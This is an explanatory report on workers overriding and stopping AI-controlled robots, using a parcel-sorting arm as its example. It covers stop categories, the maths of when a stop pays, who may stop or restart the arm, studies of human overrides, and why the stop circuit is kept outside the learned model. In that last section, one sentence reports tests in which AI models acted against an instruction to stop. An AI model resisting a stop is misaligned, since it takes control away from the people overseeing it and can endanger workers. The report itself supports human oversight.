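# Overriding and stopping AI-controlled robots at work: controls, confidence signals and protection for workers

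## What it takes for a worker to override a machine

In warehouses, factories and hospitals, people work next to machines that run on machine learning. An override is any decision by a worker that goes against what such a system proposes or is doing, from rejecting one output to halting the machine. Employers often tell workers that they may override, but whether workers can do so in practice depends on where the override button is, what the screen shows, how fast the robot arm moves, and what happened to the last person who pressed the button.

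### A parcel-sorting arm

In an invented example, a robot arm in a parcel depot lifts parcels off a conveyor belt and puts each one on an outgoing cart. One worker stands beside it with a screen and a stop button. The arm handles 1,000 parcels in an eight-hour shift, or one about every 29 seconds. Twenty picks go wrong, an average of one every 24 minutes, because the arm drops a parcel, lifts two at once, tears a label or uses the wrong cart.

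A fault rate of 20 in 1,000 is realistic. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, ran two million picks in Amazon Robotics test cells. The arm missed 2.23% of picks with the older method and 1.80% with an improved one. It also lifted several parcels at once in just under 1% of picks, so 20 in 1,000 is if anything a little low. After a miss, the parcel is either still on the belt, where the arm can try again, or on the floor, where a person has to deal with it.

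Three layers of equipment produce each movement. The top layer, a learned model, chooses what to do. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works in an Amazon robot fleet that handled up to five million packages a day. A camera photographs the pile from above, and software marks out the separate packages. The system then lists candidate picks, each with a point to touch, an angle of approach and a set of suction cups to switch on. A model trained on about 395,000 past picks estimates each candidate's probability of success and ranks them. Software checks the candidates in that order, and the arm carries out the first one it can reach without a collision.

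A conventional controller turns the model's chosen pick into motor commands for each joint. It would move the arm just as smoothly if the model had chosen the wrong parcel.

A separate safety system limits both. ISO (2025), the international standards body, lists its functions in ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots. They include the emergency stop (a manual halt for immediate danger), the protective stop (a halt from which work can resume in an orderly way), speed monitoring and limits on motion. At the depot, a floor scanner slows the arm when the worker comes near and halts it when they come within reach, whatever the model has chosen. Developers of newer robots also keep the safety system separate from the model. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a developer's report on a general-purpose robot model, describes separate low-level subsystems for tasks such as collision avoidance.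 In a demonstration in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025), a learned model without an added safety layer drove the robot into the table.

In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that filters that enforce physical limits cannot detect task-level mistakes, or infer from context that handing someone a knife is dangerous. If a robot arm puts a box of medicine on the wrong cart while staying within its permitted speed and zone, these filters will not stop it, and the worker may be the only check left.

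### Why a learned model fails less predictably

A conventional robot replays a program. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, tells its inspectors in its technical manual that a robot's movement is predictable if the workpiece and surroundings stay constant, although complex programs contain rare movements that still surprise people. If somebody shifts the belt by five centimetres, a robot running a fixed program without sensors misses every parcel by that distance, and anyone watching can work out why within a few parcels.

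A learned model generalises from examples, and nobody can tell by inspecting it where it will fail to generalise. The clearest cases come from vision-language-action models, a newer design that maps camera images and a written instruction directly to movements. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) reports that one of them, π0, succeeded in about 65.3% of benchmark tasks from the camera angle used in training, but in 6.3% after a 15-degree rotation of the camera.

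It is also hard to guess which changes will most affect a robot's performance. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested several such models under altered conditions and found that changes to the camera viewpoint and the robot's starting position reduced performance most, while lighting and background had comparatively little effect. *AnyCamVLA* (2026), summarizing these and similar tests, reports that camera changes cut success rates from over 90% to below 30%. A worker might well expect dim light to matter more than a slightly turned camera, because dim light makes a person's own job harder.

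These are benchmark results, and the two 2026 camera papers both propose fixes for this weakness. A depot would also bolt its camera to a frame, and its sorting model may be much narrower than π0, so nobody should expect a collapse from 65% to 6% on a given shift. But it is probably still true that a change that looks trivial to a bystander can make a reliable robot unreliable, with no warning from the last few hundred good picks. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a thesis on verifiable robots, makes the general point that a high success rate does not establish that a particular execution meets every constraint. A worker can therefore infer little from the arm's 98% success rate about the parcel it is holding now.

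### The terms, with an instance of each

A frontline worker is someone who works beside, supervises or depends on an AI-controlled system during the task. Aspen Digital's *Frontline AI Cheat Sheet* defines frontline workers by pay and industry, typically as people earning $22 an hour or less in manufacturing, retail, shipping and logistics. That definition fits the depot but would exclude most doctors who use diagnostic software, even though they face the same problem.

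| Term | Meaning | At the sorting arm |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Any decision by a worker contrary to what the system proposes or is doing | The screen proposes cart 4; the worker reads the label and sends the parcel to cart 7 |
| Stop | An override that halts the machine or the process | The worker sees two envelopes stuck together and presses the button |
| Takeover | The passing of control from the system to a person while the task continues | The worker steers the arm by hand to set down a leaking box, then carries on sorting |
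| Confidence signal | Anything the system shows about how likely its output or action is to be right | The screen shows "62%" beside the next pick |
| Escalation path | The fixed route by which a stop or concern reaches people able to resolve it | The stop alerts the shift lead, who can call the engineer responsible for the model |
| Retaliation | Any disadvantage that an employer imposes on a worker for an override, a stop or a report | After a third stop in one week, the manager moves the worker to night shifts |

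Taking over from a robot is more demanding for a worker than stopping it. Stopping the arm gives the worker time to think, but a worker who takes over has to do the job immediately, relying on what they understood of the situation a second earlier.

### Three conditions, multiplied

An override succeeds only if the worker notices the fault, can act in time and is willing to act. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on philosophy, psychology and law to reach a similar list. They say a person overseeing an AI system needs "epistemic access" (knowing enough about the situation), "causal power" (being able to change it), self-control, and "fitting intentions" (wanting to reduce the risk). The two lists match only loosely. For instance, theirs places attention under self-control, but at the sorting arm attention determines whether the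 worker notices anything.

It is hard to notice a robot's mistakes when 980 picks out of 1,000 go well. People who watch a reliable system turn their attention elsewhere, which Sterz and colleagues call rational because something is rarely wrong. Making a robot more reliable can therefore make workers less likely to notice when it fails.

Whether a worker can override a machine in time depends on how far away the control is and how many seconds they have. If a robot arm lets go of a parcel three seconds after lifting it, the worker has those three seconds to see the problem, decide and reach the button. Sterz and colleagues call a control that only seems to give influence, such as a broken stop button, a "pseudo-option". A working button four metres away is not much better when the worker has so little time to reach it.

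A worker's willingness to override a machine depends on what they expect to happen next. A stop holds up the belt and brings a supervisor over, and a worker who expects trouble from that will let a doubtful envelope go. Sterz and colleagues suggest that even having to file a report after each override can put people off if they think they could not explain themselves well. Legal protection and the way managers respond to a stop both affect willingness. So does formal authority. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on human-centred industrial systems, calls it useless to communicate uncertainty to an operator who has no authority to act on it.

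Because all three have to hold for the same fault, their probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{override succeeds}) = P(\text{notices}) \times P(\text{in time} \mid \text{notices}) \times P(\text{willing} \mid \text{notices, in time})$$

The bar means "given that", so the last factor is the share of faults the worker acts on, out of those they noticed and could still have stopped.

Suppose the depot has good equipment. The worker notices 90% of faults and has time to stop 90% of those, but acts on only half of the faults they could stop. The worker therefore stops about 41% of all faults (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5). Of the 20 faults in a shift, the worker notices 18, could stop about 16 and stops about 8, so about 12 go through.

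If the company buys a perfect screen and a perfect button, noticing and timing both rise to 1, and the result is 0.5, or 10 faults out of 20. Raising willingness from 0.5 to 0.9 without changing the equipment achieves more, with a result of 0.73, or nearly 15 faults out of 20.

The figure of 0.5 may be optimistic. The *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015) from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) cites a 2010 study of 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, who stepped in on 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. With 0.39 in the formula, the worker stops about 6 faults out of 20. The comparison is rough because those workers were watching other people, and one reason they gave for holding back was that the other person might get angry. That reason doesn't apply to a robot arm, although a supervisor might get angry at the worker for stopping it.

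The formula is easy to misuse in a few ways:

- The factors affect one another. A screen that flags every slightly odd parcel may raise noticing and at the same time teach workers to shrug the flags off. Three figures measured separately, on different people, do not simply multiply.
- An average of 0.5 can mean that every worker acts half the time, or that half the workers always act and the other half never do. With one worker per arm, the second case gives shifts with 16 stops and shifts with none, and it probably needs a different remedy.
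- The product counts only faults. A worker who also halts 1 in 100 of the 980 good picks adds about 10 false stops (stops made when nothing was going wrong), which is more than the 8 correct ones.
- It gives a torn label the same weight as a crushed hand.

### Where the idea comes from

Toyota's tradition is the oldest of the three behind the worker's override. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026) traces it to a 1924 automatic loom that stopped itself when it detected certain problems. On the assembly line, a worker pulls a rope, a numbered lamp calls the supervisor, and the line halts at the end of the current job cycle, according to the company booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026). A reply to a reader's question in Toyota's *Andon* guide confirms that the line stops only if nobody has solved the problem by then.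 The cord is therefore mainly a way to call for help with problems such as a loose bolt, and would be far too slow if a worker's hand were trapped.

Hazardous industries developed stop-work authority, an employer's rule that any worker may halt work they believe is unsafe. Chevron had such a rule at its refinery in Richmond, California, in August 2012, when some of the workers around a leaking pipe recommended shutting the unit down. They had noticed the danger and had time to act, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that they left the decision to the managers present instead of invoking the rule. The pipe ruptured and caught fire. The Board later recommended that California give workers authority to stop work until the employer resolves the matter or the regulator intervenes.

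Lawmakers have applied this idea to AI, calling it human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. In the United States, *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) finds a group of bills that would give workers the right to "reject, modify, and override" a system's output, including a federal bill for healthcare workers and a California bill for critical infrastructure. But *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight gives people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do it. The depot worker would be in that position if the company named them the arm's overseer but left the button four metres away.

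## Deciding who may override what

An employer who has named a worker to oversee the arm still has to decide, for each kind of override, who may make it, on what grounds, and who may restart the arm. Sending one parcel to a different cart and switching the arm off for a week are both overrides, but hardly any employer would give the same people authority over both.

### Six interventions in rising order

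The smallest intervention at the sorting arm is to reject one output, such as a proposed pick or cart. The next smallest is a pause, in which the arm finishes its current movement and then waits. The takeover, the protective stop and the emergency stop rank above the pause. The emergency stop has priority over every other command and needs a deliberate reset. The largest intervention is to withdraw the system from service, so that nobody uses the arm until someone has found out what is wrong.

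For the depot, a sensible division of authority might look like this:

| Intervention | Who may do it | Sufficient grounds | What a mistake costs | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one output | The worker at the arm | The worker thinks another choice is better | A few seconds, or one parcel on the wrong cart | Nobody needs to, because the arm carries on |
| Pause | Anyone who works near the arm | Any doubt worth a look | Under a minute of sorting | The worker at the arm |
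| Take over | Workers who have passed a practical test on this arm | The arm is stuck, or holds something it cannot put down safely | A dropped load or a collision | The worker who took over, after checking that the area is clear |
| Protective stop | Anyone present | A likely fault that would cost more than the stop, or possible danger to someone | Some minutes of sorting | The worker at the arm after a parcel fault, the shift lead after possible danger |
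| Emergency stop | Anyone present, including visitors | A reasonable belief that someone may get hurt | A longer halt, perhaps a dropped parcel | A named and trained person, after inspecting the area |
| Withdraw from service | The site manager or the responsible engineer, at any worker's request | A fault keeps coming back, or nobody can explain it | Days of sorting by hand | The manager and the engineer together, in writing |

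Each intervention interrupts more work than the one before, but does not always require more skill. A visitor can use an emergency stop correctly, while taking over the arm requires knowing how it moves and what it will do when the operator lets go. Authority to intervene therefore cannot simply follow rank, with junior staff limited to small interventions and large ones reserved for senior staff.

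### When a stop pays for itself

Suppose a stop at the depot costs 40 euros in lost sorting time, and a damaged load costs 2,000. The worker sees a heavy box tilt under the suction cups. If *p* is the probability that the pick is going wrong, letting the arm carry on costs *p* × 2,000 euros on average. Stopping costs 40 euros whether or not anything was wrong. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

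$$p \times C_{\text{fault}} > C_{\text{stop}}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C_{\text{stop}}}{C_{\text{fault}}} = \frac{40}{2000} = 0.02$$

So the worker should stop the arm whenever the chance of a damaged load is above 2%. A worker who waits until the chance reaches 50% accepts an average loss of 1,000 euros to save 40.

With a threshold this low, most correct decisions to stop will look like mistakes afterwards. If the worker stops the arm 50 times when the chance of a fault is exactly 2%, about 49 of the stops will be false. The 50 stops cost 2,000 euros, the price of the one load they save. At 10%, nine stops in ten are still false, but ten stops cost 400 euros and save a load worth 2,000. A manager who judges workers by how often their stops turned up a fault would penalise people for following the rule.

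When a fault is cheap to fix, only a cheap intervention is worthwhile. If a torn label costs 10 euros to put right, a 40-euro stop can never pay, because the chance of a fault would have to exceed 400%. Rejecting the pick might cost 1 euro, which pays when the chance is above 10%. Pausing to look is worth more when the load is valuable. If a pause costs 5 euros and one look settles whether there is a fault, the worker should pause over a 2,000-euro load when the chance of a fault is above roughly 0.25%.

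The rule assumes that the stop prevents the whole loss. If the worker reaches the button in time only half the time, the threshold doubles to 4%. The threshold falls if the fault will repeat. For example, if someone has knocked the camera, carrying on may spoil the next ten picks as well as this one. No worker can tell a 2% risk from a 4% risk by eye in three seconds, so the employer has to calculate the threshold beforehand and turn it into an instruction workers can follow, such as "stop if a box from the fragile line tilts".

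### Why danger to people stays out of the sum

An employer could put a price on an injury and apply the same rule. If it priced a crushed hand at 500,000 euros (an invented figure), the threshold would be 40 divided by 500,000, or 1 in 12,500. A worker could follow the rule by accepting a risk just below that on every pick, and at 1,000 picks a shift, the arm would crush a hand about every 13 shifts on average.

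The sum also adds together losses that fall on different people, since the employer saves the 40 euros and the worker loses the hand. A recital in the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (1989), the EU's framework law on safety at work, says that workers' safety "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations". An employer could borrow a test from the US rules for offshore oil and gas work, published in the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations. Under that test, personnel may stop work, regardless of what the stop will cost, when a condition could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm, and the danger is imminent.

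A reasonable belief that someone may get hurt should be enough to justify stopping the arm. No workplace runs at zero risk, and whoever set the arm's speed has already traded some safety for output. But an engineer makes that trade in advance, with data, and can add a guard or slow the arm down, while a worker with three seconds to act can't do either. If half the picks in a shift meet that test, the manager should take the arm out of service instead of leaving the worker to stop it 500 times.

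### Whether people's overrides improve results

So far this report has assumed that the worker's judgement is sound. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested that judgement in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, with 27 staff and doctoral students from an Australian research agency and a university. Each participant watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel networks, aiming to cover as much ground as possible within a time limit. The researchers arranged for the robot to run into trouble on each map, for instance in a narrow tunnel or at a dead end. Participants could intervene once per mission by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. The robot's movements came from a recording, so everyone saw the same events until they intervened. The researchers then ran the simulation forward from each waypoint and compared the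 area covered with the area the robot covered alone.

Eleven participants were novices with little or no experience of AI, robotics or similar simulations. Another eleven were intermediates, who knew something about robotics but were new to this simulator, and five had substantial experience. The novices stepped in earliest. The other two groups tended to wait until the robot was closer to failure, which gave it time to free itself. The robot covered significantly more ground with help from experienced or intermediate participants than it did alone. Help from novices made no significant difference (p = 0.13), and some novices left the robot worse off than if they had not intervened. On one map, novices and intermediates sent it into the narrow tunnel that was the original problem.

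On the third map, the robot working alone beat the humans. It had no serious difficulty until late in the mission, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected that choice.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their skill. Among the 19 who rated their confidence out of ten, novices averaged 7.0 and experienced participants 6.8, while intermediates averaged 4.2.

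The study is small, and the group that did best had five people. A result of p = 0.13 with eleven novices cannot show that novices add nothing. The analysis also appears to treat the 108 missions as independent, although each person ran four, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are. But the finding that some well-meant interventions make things worse does not depend on the statistics.

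Field studies of software recommendations have larger samples and real stakes, although none involves a robot. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, whose merchants could override a data-driven tool for stocking decisions. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, but increased profits on products whose sales were still growing and reduced them on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that the tool has little sales history for newer products, so the merchants' own knowledge is more useful.

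*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a research summary on forecasting at a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts when they overrode the model selectively, where past data were scarce or conditions were uncertain. Overrides could do harm when managers were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives.

In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied packers in Alibaba's warehouses, where software prescribes which items go into which box and in what order. The packers departed from the prescription for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time. Some packers had information the software lacked and found a better solution. Others were unwilling or unable to pack exactly as prescribed.

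The researchers then built a model to predict when packers would switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, packers moved 23.8% of these packages to a larger box, compared with 29.5% under the old software, and their average packing time was 4.5% lower. Alibaba achieved this by changing the algorithm, and packers could still override its instructions.

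The closest study to the depot worker's problem is about child welfare, because it shows what people do when the machine is wrong and nobody has told them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a hotline in Allegheny County in the United States, where call workers decide whether a report of possible maltreatment needs an investigation. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records. It labelled some high-risk cases "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to turn those down. A technical fault then fed wrong inputs into the tool, so some workers saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's launch.

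Workers sent 66% of cases labelled "mandatory" to investigation, compared with 57% of those given the label by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. After the investigations, the agency opened services for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, so the workers were probably recognising real need. Outside the highest scores, they were not as good at spotting scores that were too high.

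The gap between 66% and 57% is modest, and the tool's errors were often small. De-Arteaga and colleagues also studied past decisions, so they could not isolate what helped. They suggest it probably helped that the workers could still open the underlying records, which held the correct data, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed.

Some of this applies to robots. In each field study, people seem to have added most where they had information that the algorithm lacked. A depot worker has such information when a box is wet underneath or when somebody has just bumped the camera frame. But the worker may also reject a pick because the proposed cart is awkward to reach, which is more like the packer who takes a bigger box to save trouble. The depot worker also has only a few seconds to decide, whereas a call worker can open a file and read it. A new employee who has never sorted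 parcels by hand also lacks the kind of experience the call workers had.

A study's average will also understate the value of having someone who can step in if no costly failure happens during the study period. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, recall unsupervised algorithms that priced a textbook at $23 million and put thousands of products on sale for a penny, with losses of up to £100,000 for many small sellers.

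A more basic limit is that in all these studies people replaced the machine's decision with their own, whether about a waypoint, stocking, a box or screening, and nobody simply stopped the machine. The evidence that overrides can do harm therefore covers only replaced decisions, and it leaves open how well untrained people would use a stop button.

### Everyone may stop, or only trained staff may intervene

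One reason to let everyone stop the arm is that the first person to see a sleeve caught in the belt may be a cleaner or a driver collecting a cart, and there is no time to fetch someone with a certificate. The stopping rule also supports letting them stop it to protect valuable loads, since a false stop costs 40 euros and a missed one can cost 2,000.

But the cost of false stops adds up. A worker who makes 10 false stops and 8 correct ones in a shift costs the depot 720 euros, which is worthwhile only if the 8 faults would have cost an average of at least 90 euros each. Torn labels would cost less than that. In Jiang and colleagues' study, novices stepped in earliest, which suggests that inexperienced people might also stop a robot that was about to recover on its own.

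Employers who want to restrict intervention can also argue that an algorithm's accuracy can't be measured properly unless the algorithm is in control. Essentially this argument appeared in an internal Amazon document responding to managers' complaints about staffing software, according to a Business Insider report relayed in HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*. The software recommends how many staff each part of a warehouse needs and where to move them. Managers complained that it took people away after brief dips in parcel volume and ignored who was good at which job. One asked the engineers to switch it off immediately and said he would explain later. According to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, Amazon plans stricter controls to reduce manual overrides. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the company was testing the software at a small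 number of US sites and that managers still made the final staffing decisions.

The document's argument has some merit, because once a manager overrides a recommendation, nobody learns how it would have turned out. That might justify a limited trial in which managers follow the software's staffing plan and someone records the results. It cannot justify removing a stop button, because finding out what happens when a robot isn't stopped could mean letting a worker get injured.

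For steering, the argument for trained staff is much stronger. A bad waypoint can be worse than no intervention, and a clumsy takeover of a sorting arm can swing a heavy box into a colleague. The EU directive also requires employers to let only adequately instructed workers into areas of serious and specific danger. At the depot, this rule would cover anyone who reaches into the arm's working area to free a parcel.

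Deciding who counts as "trained" is difficult. Jiang and colleagues' novices had watched an instruction video, practised with the controls and taken a quiz on the task, which is about as much as many workplace inductions offer. They still did no measurably better than the robot alone, and they were as confident as the experts. Employers should therefore test people on the particular robot before letting them take it over, and include situations where the right choice is to wait.

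### A universal stop with a restricted restart

The two positions are compatible if the first applies to stopping and the second to steering and restarting. The offshore rules in the eCFR combine them for dangerous work. All personnel have the authority to stop work "without fear of reprisal", and whoever receives an instruction to stop must comply immediately. Work may resume only when the person with "Ultimate Work Authority", the one individual in overall charge of the facility, determines that the danger is over. Someone must record that decision in writing.

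Allegheny County's rule was similarly asymmetric. A call worker could send any case to investigation without approval, but needed it to turn down a case labeled "mandatory", which might leave a child in danger. Workers still turned down about a third of the mandatory cases.

At the sorting arm the compromise runs into several practical problems:

- **Halting can itself be dangerous.** If the arm is holding a heavy box above someone and a stop releases the suction, the box falls. The offshore rules make the person in charge of the work responsible for stopping it in an orderly and safe way. A robot gives nobody time for that, so the button that everyone may press has to produce a safe halt from any position, which is a matter for the engineers.
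- **Halting may not be enough.** If the arm has pinned a colleague against the belt, someone has to move it, and the only person with permission may be at lunch. The EU directive requires employers to make sure that workers can act on their own knowledge when danger is serious and imminent and they cannot reach their superior. The restriction on steering therefore needs an exception for freeing a trapped person, and everyone near the arm should know how to release it.
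- **Small stops would swamp the shift lead.** A worker who stops 16 double picks and torn labels in a shift cannot wait for permission each time. The worker should be able to restart after an ordinary parcel fault. The restriction should apply after possible danger to a person, or when nobody can say why the arm did what it did.

A slow restart also raises the threshold for stopping. If the only person who may restart the arm takes half an hour to arrive, about 62 parcels wait. Suppose this delay raises the cost of a stop from 40 to 400 euros. The threshold for a 2,000-euro load then rises from 2% to 20%, and a worker who puts the risk at 15% would be right under the rule to let a doubtful box go. A restriction meant to make restarting safer would therefore lead to fewer stops. The employer can avoid this only by having someone with restart authority close by on every shift. The offshore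 rules require all personnel to know at all times who holds ultimate authority, including when it passes from one person to another.

Whoever holds that authority will often also have a production target. A shift lead with a full belt and a waiting lorry faces the kind of pressure that made some retail managers' overrides harmful, and restarting the arm too early could injure someone. Under the EU directive, employers must not ask people to resume work while a serious and imminent danger remains, except in exceptional cases and for duly substantiated reasons. A depot could also require the shift lead, before restarting the arm, to hear from the person who pressed the button, and to call the engineer if the two disagree about whether the danger has passed.

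## Building controls that stop the machine or hand it over

Anyone may stop the sorting arm, so it has to halt safely from any position. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) makes the designer responsible for this by requiring that people can decide to press an emergency stop without having to think about what it will do. An engineer therefore has to decide in advance what the motors, brakes and suction cups will do in the second after someone presses the stop.

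### What happens after a stop command

IEC 60204-1 (*Safety of machinery*, 2021), the standard for machines' electrical equipment, divides stops into three categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for the company's robot arms.

| Category | What the machine does | Power afterwards | Effect at the sorting arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | Off | The driving force disappears soonest, but the arm may leave its path as it slows |
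| 1 | Brakes under power, then cuts it | Off | The arm slows in an orderly way, so the box is less likely to swing or come loose |
| 2 | Brakes under power and holds still | On | The arm keeps its position and can carry on immediately |

A Category 0 stop can be less safe than it sounds. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, describes it as an uncontrolled stop because nothing steers the machine while it slows. In most industrial arms, springs close a brake on each joint when the power goes, and the jolt can shake a box loose. Category 1 avoids the jolt but needs the drives to work properly for a moment longer, so it is unreliable if the drives have failed.

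ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop and leaves the choice between them to a risk assessment. Category 2 suits a pause, but it does not by itself make it safe to reach into the arm's working area, because the drives stay powered and a fault could still move the arm. ISO 10218-1 lists a separate safety function for this, monitored standstill, which checks that a powered robot stays still.

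If cutting the arm's power also stops the vacuum pump, the arm may drop the box. ISO 13850 notes that some auxiliary equipment, such as magnetic clamps and brakes, may have to keep running through an emergency stop. The pump similarly needs a power supply separate from the arm's, and ideally a valve that traps the vacuum if the whole building loses power.

The designer also has to decide how much of the line each button stops, which ISO 13850 calls its span of control. The default is the whole machine, with exceptions where stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. At the depot, a button that stops the arm but not the belt won't help someone whose sleeve is caught in the belt. If two buttons have different spans, workers have to be able to tell them apart at a glance, and the standard requires each span to be identifiable.

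An emergency stop must not make it harder to free a trapped person. ISO 10218-1 has a section on moving a robot without drive power, and another on what the instruction handbook must say about it. Workers should practise moving the actual arm this way, because releasing a brake by hand can let a joint sag under its own weight, possibly onto the person they are trying to free.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 also adds a safety function for a normal stop. According to IBF Solutions' technical article *The new standards for industrial robots*, this function is for occasions such as the end of a shift, should halt the robot without it dropping its load, and is partly meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Without such a control, a worker who sees two envelopes stuck together can only use the emergency stop, which then requires an inspection and reset. That extra work makes stopping harder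 to justify under the cost rule in the previous section.

### How far the robot travels before it halts

Suppose a robot is moving at 1 m/s towards a person. A worker sees the danger, decides to act and reaches the button, which takes 2 seconds. The robot then brakes evenly to a standstill in 0.5 seconds. While it brakes, its average speed is half its starting speed, so the total distance is

$$d = v\,t_{\text{reach}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v\,t_{\text{brake}} = (1 \times 2) + (\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 0.5) = 2.25 \text{ m}$$

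The robot travels 2 of those 2.25 metres before it starts to brake. Halving the braking time would shorten the stopping distance by 12.5 cm, while a button the worker could reach a second sooner would shorten it by 1 metre.

The same braking force gives these distances in other cases. The scanner's delay of 0.1 seconds is an invented but plausible figure.

| Case | Before braking | While braking | Total |
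|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s, worker presses after 2 s | 2.00 m | 0.25 m | 2.25 m |
| 2 m/s, worker presses after 2 s | 4.00 m | 1.00 m | 5.00 m |
| 0.25 m/s, worker presses after 2 s | 0.50 m | 0.02 m | 0.52 m |
| 1 m/s, scanner triggers after 0.1 s | 0.10 m | 0.25 m | 0.35 m |

Anyone standing less than 2 metres in front of the robot gets hit at full speed, even though the worker made no mistake. Two seconds is also an optimistic estimate. If the button is four metres away, a worker walking briskly needs about 2.5 more seconds to reach it, and the robot travels another 2.5 metres in that time.

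So a button cannot replace automatic detection of people. ISO 13850 likewise requires an emergency stop to complement safeguards, not substitute for them. The reliability requirements in the 2025 robot standard probably reflect this principle too. Engineers grade safety functions by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest), according to how often they may fail dangerously. IBF Solutions reports that the default in ISO 10218-2, the part on installed robots, is level c for the emergency stop and level d for the protective stop triggered by a scanner or light curtain. Level c means fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours of operation, and level d fewer than one. The stricter level makes sense for a function that protects people many times a shift.

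Two of the arrangements in ISO 10218-2 protect people without anyone pressing a button. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows and halts as someone approaches, like the arm at the depot. With power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but the force must stay under set limits. The standard distinguishes between a brief push that a person can move away from and a clamp that traps them. It also sets separate limits on pressure, which matter most for sharp edges on a tool or workpiece. A robot that is harmless when empty may therefore need a new assessment once it starts carrying metal brackets.

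Workers still need a stop button because a detector only covers the dangers its designers expected. A floor scanner can detect a leg, but not smoke, a leaking bottle or a colleague being pulled in by their sleeve on the far side of the belt.

Employers should check a half-second braking time, because an arm usually takes longer to stop when it is carrying a heavy load or is fully stretched. ISO 10218-1 has a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and distance, so an employer can ask the manufacturer for these figures, then measure them on the installed arm with the heaviest parcel it will handle.

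### Keeping the stop circuit out of the model

According to ABB's *Safety manual for robot*, emergency and protective stop signals enter the controller of its robots through dedicated safety inputs or safety-rated communication protocols, and trigger a category 0 or category 1 stop. The learned model that chooses the picks has no part in this process, though it can be notified afterwards that the arm has halted.

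A stop sent to the model as an instruction would depend on the component that the worker has most reason to distrust at that moment, though it would be cheaper to build, particularly with newer models that already take spoken or written commands. If the model has mistaken a forearm for a parcel, the same error could affect how it handles the stop. The instruction would also have to wait for the model's next output, and a robot moving at 1 m/s travels another 10 cm for each tenth of a second of delay. In some tests, AI models have acted against an instruction to stop.

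Engineers also couldn't show by testing alone that a model is reliable enough. To be 95% confident that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, they would need about three million hours of testing without one. That would take one robot about 340 years of continuous running, or a thousand robots about four months. The count would arguably start again with each update to the model. By contrast, a relay and a safety controller are simple enough for engineers to calculate failure rates from their parts and layout.

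In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) assessed 324 models that can handle objects against 149 criteria for industrial use, covering both the models and the systems around them. A language model made most of the 48,276 judgements, using a conservative procedure that the researchers checked against experts. Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria, and they tended to be strong in one area and weak in the rest. The researchers list safe operation under uncertainty among the capabilities still needed, and they treat response time and safety gating (checks that can block a model's commands before they reach the motors) as practical constraints on putting a model in a factory. The overall scores are weak evidence of how well any one model can be interrupted, and the conservative procedure may have marked down models whose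 developers documented less. Still, the results give buyers little reason to assume that a capable model comes with a dependable way to interrupt it.

There is a reasonable argument for giving the model some role in stopping the robot, because a model with a camera might recognise dangers that depend on context, such as handing over a knife, which the safety system misses. The safe way to use that ability is to let the model trigger a stop but not block, delay or release one. If it triggers a stop unnecessarily, the depot loses some sorting time.

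Smaller overrides, such as rejecting a proposed cart or pausing after the current parcel, can go through ordinary software because they put nobody in danger if the screen freezes. But a worker in a hurry may press "pause" on a frozen screen and expect the arm to halt, so the on-screen control should look nothing like the emergency button.

When a stopped arm restarts, it may make a movement that the model planned from a picture taken before someone reached in to free a parcel. Under ISO 13850, the controls must ignore start commands while the emergency stop is active, and resetting the button must not start the machine. The depot's engineers should also make the arm discard the old plan and take a new picture before it moves.

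### Robots that drive away from the button

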